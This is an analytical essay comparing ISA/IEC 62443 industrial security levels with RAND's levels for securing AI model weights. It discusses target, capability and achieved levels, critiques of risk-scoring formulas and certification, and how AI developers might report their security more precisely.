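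Choosing the target values is difficult. A 2015 draft of the part on risk assessment gave an example formula. The user rates the likelihood and impact of an incident from 1 to 5, multiplies the two ratings, divides by 4, subtracts 1/4 and rounds down, with a maximum of 4. A likely but minor incident scores 4 × 2 = 8, which gives 8/4 − 1/4 = 1.75 and a target of SL1. A possible incident of moderate impact scores 3 × 3 = 9, which gives exactly 2 and a target of SL2. A one-point difference between scores based on rough guesses therefore moves the target from protection against accidental misuse to protection against deliberate attack.

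Braband, who works at Siemens, objected that the ratings only rank things, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. In a typical example of this kind of scoring, two incidents with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The formula also produces one number where the standards call for seven, and it treats a level as an amount of risk reduction, although other parts of the standards define levels by type of attacker. He called the result "pseudo-quantification pretending unjustified accuracy". Critics could make the false-precision objection about AI in nearly the same words. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) repeats the criticism and calls it a fallacy to calculate risk reduction for security the way engineers do for safety.

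Braband's alternative starts with 1 for every requirement and raises a value only in response to a specific threat. If an attacker could exploit weak logins and loose user rights, the vector becomes (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If there is also a serious threat to integrity, it might become (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The values still depend on judgement, but each has a reason that a colleague can dispute.

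### An AI developer with three achieved levels

The same distinctions could apply to an AI developer. This illustration applies RAND's levels to an invented company and replaces the seven requirements with three areas of security.

| Area | Target | Capability | Achieved | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | No gap: the company has guards, logs all access and bans devices near the weights |
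| Staff | SL4 | SL4 | SL2 | The access system can demand a second person's approval, but managers have turned this off, and nobody runs an insider-threat programme |
| Software | SL4 | SL4 | SL3 | Staff computers have a locked-down mode with few functions, but engineers have not switched it on |

The same company could get three different ratings on the same day. A press officer who looks at the equipment could report SL4. The average of the achieved levels is (4 + 2 + 3) / 3, or SL3, and the lowest achieved level is SL2.

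SL2 is the safest number to report, but it leaves out what the company should do next. The table shows the company does not need to buy equipment. It could turn on the approval rule and the locked-down mode fairly quickly, but the insider-threat programme might take months.

Now suppose a second company has achieved SL4 for staff, SL3 for software and only SL2 for physical security, because its building is not capable of more. Its average and lowest levels are the same as the first company's, but it may need a new building, which could take years. In general, a company whose capability is below its target must buy or build something, whereas one whose achieved level is below its capability must make better use of what it has.

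A real company would need more than one target, one capability and one achieved level. RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access over the internet, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. If a company treated each environment as a zone, it would have 15 levels, three for each zone. The achieved levels would probably differ between zones, since researchers who adjust a model need closer access to its weights than customers who send it questions.

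### Certificates for products, then for plants

RAND disclaimed any compliance regime, but the industrial standards were written partly for certifiers. The 2013 standard names compliance authorities among its intended readers and explains how designers can use substitute measures during certification tests. IEC leaves certification to independent bodies.

ISASecure, ISA's certification programme, has certified commercial control products since 2007. It now has separate schemes for whole systems, components, internet-connected components, and manufacturers' product development processes.

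A product certificate covers capability. It is evidence that a controller has the security functions its level requires, but a plant may not have switched them on. The certificate also tends to reduce the vector of seven values to one number, the lowest. *IEC 62443 levels levels and more levels*, by the certification firm exida, notes that a device certified to SL1 must meet SL1 in all seven areas but may reach SL2 or SL3 in several of them. A buyer therefore learns more from the seven values than from the certified level.

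ISASecure (2024) described plant owners as relying on a patchwork of outside assessments, even though suppliers had broadly adopted the standards. Its common scheme for operating sites took effect on 17 February 2026, about 19 years after the first product certification. According to ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*, assessors examine the installed system, the owner's policies, staff training and the firms that maintain the equipment. A certificate lasts three years, with periodic reviews.

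The site scheme uses the distinction between capability and achievement. If a product already has a suitable certificate, the assessor can accept that the product has the necessary functions and go straight to checking how the owner uses them. An AI auditor could treat a certified chip or access system the same way.

However, the plant owner decides which system the assessor examines, so a company with ten plants could certify only the best one. Owners can also keep their certificates off ISASecure's public list. ISASecure expects that customers, insurers or regulators may require certification, which would give owners a reason to leave weak parts of a plant out of the assessed system.

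Certificates can also help manufacturers enter markets. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (August 2026) reported on a new scheme meant to help manufacturers comply with NSA requirements and get onto a list of products for US national security systems.

### Certified products with trivial flaws

The best evidence on the value of these certificates is discouraging. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 families of industrial products from ten major manufacturers. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability, such as a password built into the product or a command that anyone on the network could send. Of the devices whose update process the study examined, 78 per cent did not check a cryptographic signature on new firmware, the software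 that runs the device, so an attacker might be able to install a malicious version.

Yet 74 per cent of the products held at least one security certificate. Some of these came from schemes outside ISA/IEC 62443, so the figure is not a failure rate for those standards. But Wetzels and colleagues also found flaws in 62443-certified products that the certification should have caught. Two of the three authors work for Forescout, which sells monitoring for such devices and benefits when buyers doubt the products' built-in security. Every product failed, certified or not, so the certified ones may still have had fewer or milder flaws.

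Wetzels and colleagues partly blame the way assessors test. Many certifications check that a function is present but not that it withstands an attack. For instance, a product may ask for a password only in the program on the engineer's computer. The assessor sees a login screen and marks authentication as present, but an attacker can avoid the login by writing a different program. Assessors may also leave out a manufacturer's proprietary communication protocols, because undocumented ones take a long time to work out.

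The levels are cumulative, which adds to the problem. An assessor evaluating a device for SL1 checks its authentication with a test suited to accidental misuse. If the device is later evaluated for a higher level, the assessor is likely to concentrate on the additional requirements, so the original check may end up supporting a claim about state attackers. RAND's lists are also cumulative, and an AI auditor could make the same mistake with measures carried over from SL1 and SL2.

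Wetzels and colleagues also criticise the definitions themselves. They imagine a teenager with a few weeks to spare, free software and a basic knowledge of one industrial protocol. She could break most proprietary versions of that protocol, but terms such as "moderate resources" leave it unclear whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker. RAND's definitions are clearer than those in the framework it cited because they include figures for people, time and money. Those figures would put her at about OC2, regardless of how much damage she could do.

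Part 6-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) sets out an evaluation method for components that is meant to give repeatable results. Repeatability helps with the false-precision objection because two assessors should reach the same finding, but it doesn't help if both check only for the login screen.

### How engineers arrive at an achieved level

The achieved level is supposed to describe the real system, but the 2013 standard offers a simpler way to determine it. Engineers compile the requirements that match the target level, use them "as a checklist" to check the design for completeness, and take the result as the achieved level. A zone can therefore achieve SL3 on paper without anyone attacking it, or even before it starts operating.

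That is very different from IEC's formal definition of a security level, which is a "measure of confidence" that the system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. So the standards attach at least three ideas to one number: a type of attacker, a list of functions and a degree of confidence. Separating target from achieved levels did not remove this ambiguity, and RAND's scale has a similar one between the level definition and the benchmark. exida suggests treating each step up as a roughly tenfold increase in attack difficulty, but concedes that nobody has developed an accepted way to measure this.

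The achieved level also depends on how people behave after installation. The standards grade this separately with maturity levels, from 1 for an improvised process to 4 for one that staff follow consistently, measure and improve. exida points out that the standards do not connect the two scales, so a company could build and maintain an SL4 system with an improvised process, though exida doubts that such a system would stay secure.

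Part 2-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) tries to bring the two together by introducing "security protection ratings", which cover physical measures and procedures as well as technology. The implemented rating assumes that staff will follow the procedures, whereas the operated rating counts only what they have been shown to do at a given time. The AI developer in the illustration might have an implemented rating of 4 for staff, because the approval rule exists, and an operated rating of 2, because managers turned it off. IEC evidently found "achieved" still too vague, and it expects the definition of security levels to change further.

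Little published evidence shows how many plants use the full vectors. ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which ISA/IEC 62443 was the most frequently used standard for industrial security compliance. However, an owner can comply with the standards and still summarise a zone as "SL2". exida's advice to look past the single number suggests that buyers often see only that number. The standards discuss the vector in an annex provided for information, which makes it easy to skip.

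### Naming the kind of level in AI security

AI companies and their critics could easily adopt these terms, and doing so would clarify some disputes. Google DeepMind's recommended levels are targets, the December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic were estimates of achieved levels, and a chip that encrypts its own memory contributes to capability. If the December reports had described an "achieved level at or just below SL3", readers might have asked what the target was, and an editor would have found it harder to present SL3 as a "required" standard. But some outlets dropped the word "just" and might also have dropped "achieved".

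A vector of seven values would also answer the complaint that a single number hides where a gap is. It would not settle what SL4 or SL5 should require, because experts who disagree about a whole level will probably disagree about its parts. It may even make contested ratings look more scientific than a single number would.

The word "achieved" could mislead readers. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to assess accurately which real systems meet a level. An AI company under pressure to report an achieved level would probably do what the 2013 standard describes and check its design against the list. "Achieved SL3" would then sound more like a test result than "SL3" alone does, with no better evidence behind it.

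An AI company could reduce this risk by stating the basis for a level as well as whether it is a target, capability or achieved level. "SL2 achieved for stored weights, according to our own review of the list" and "SL2 achieved for stored weights, after ten outside attackers failed to copy them" are both short enough for a public document, but the second rests on much stronger evidence.
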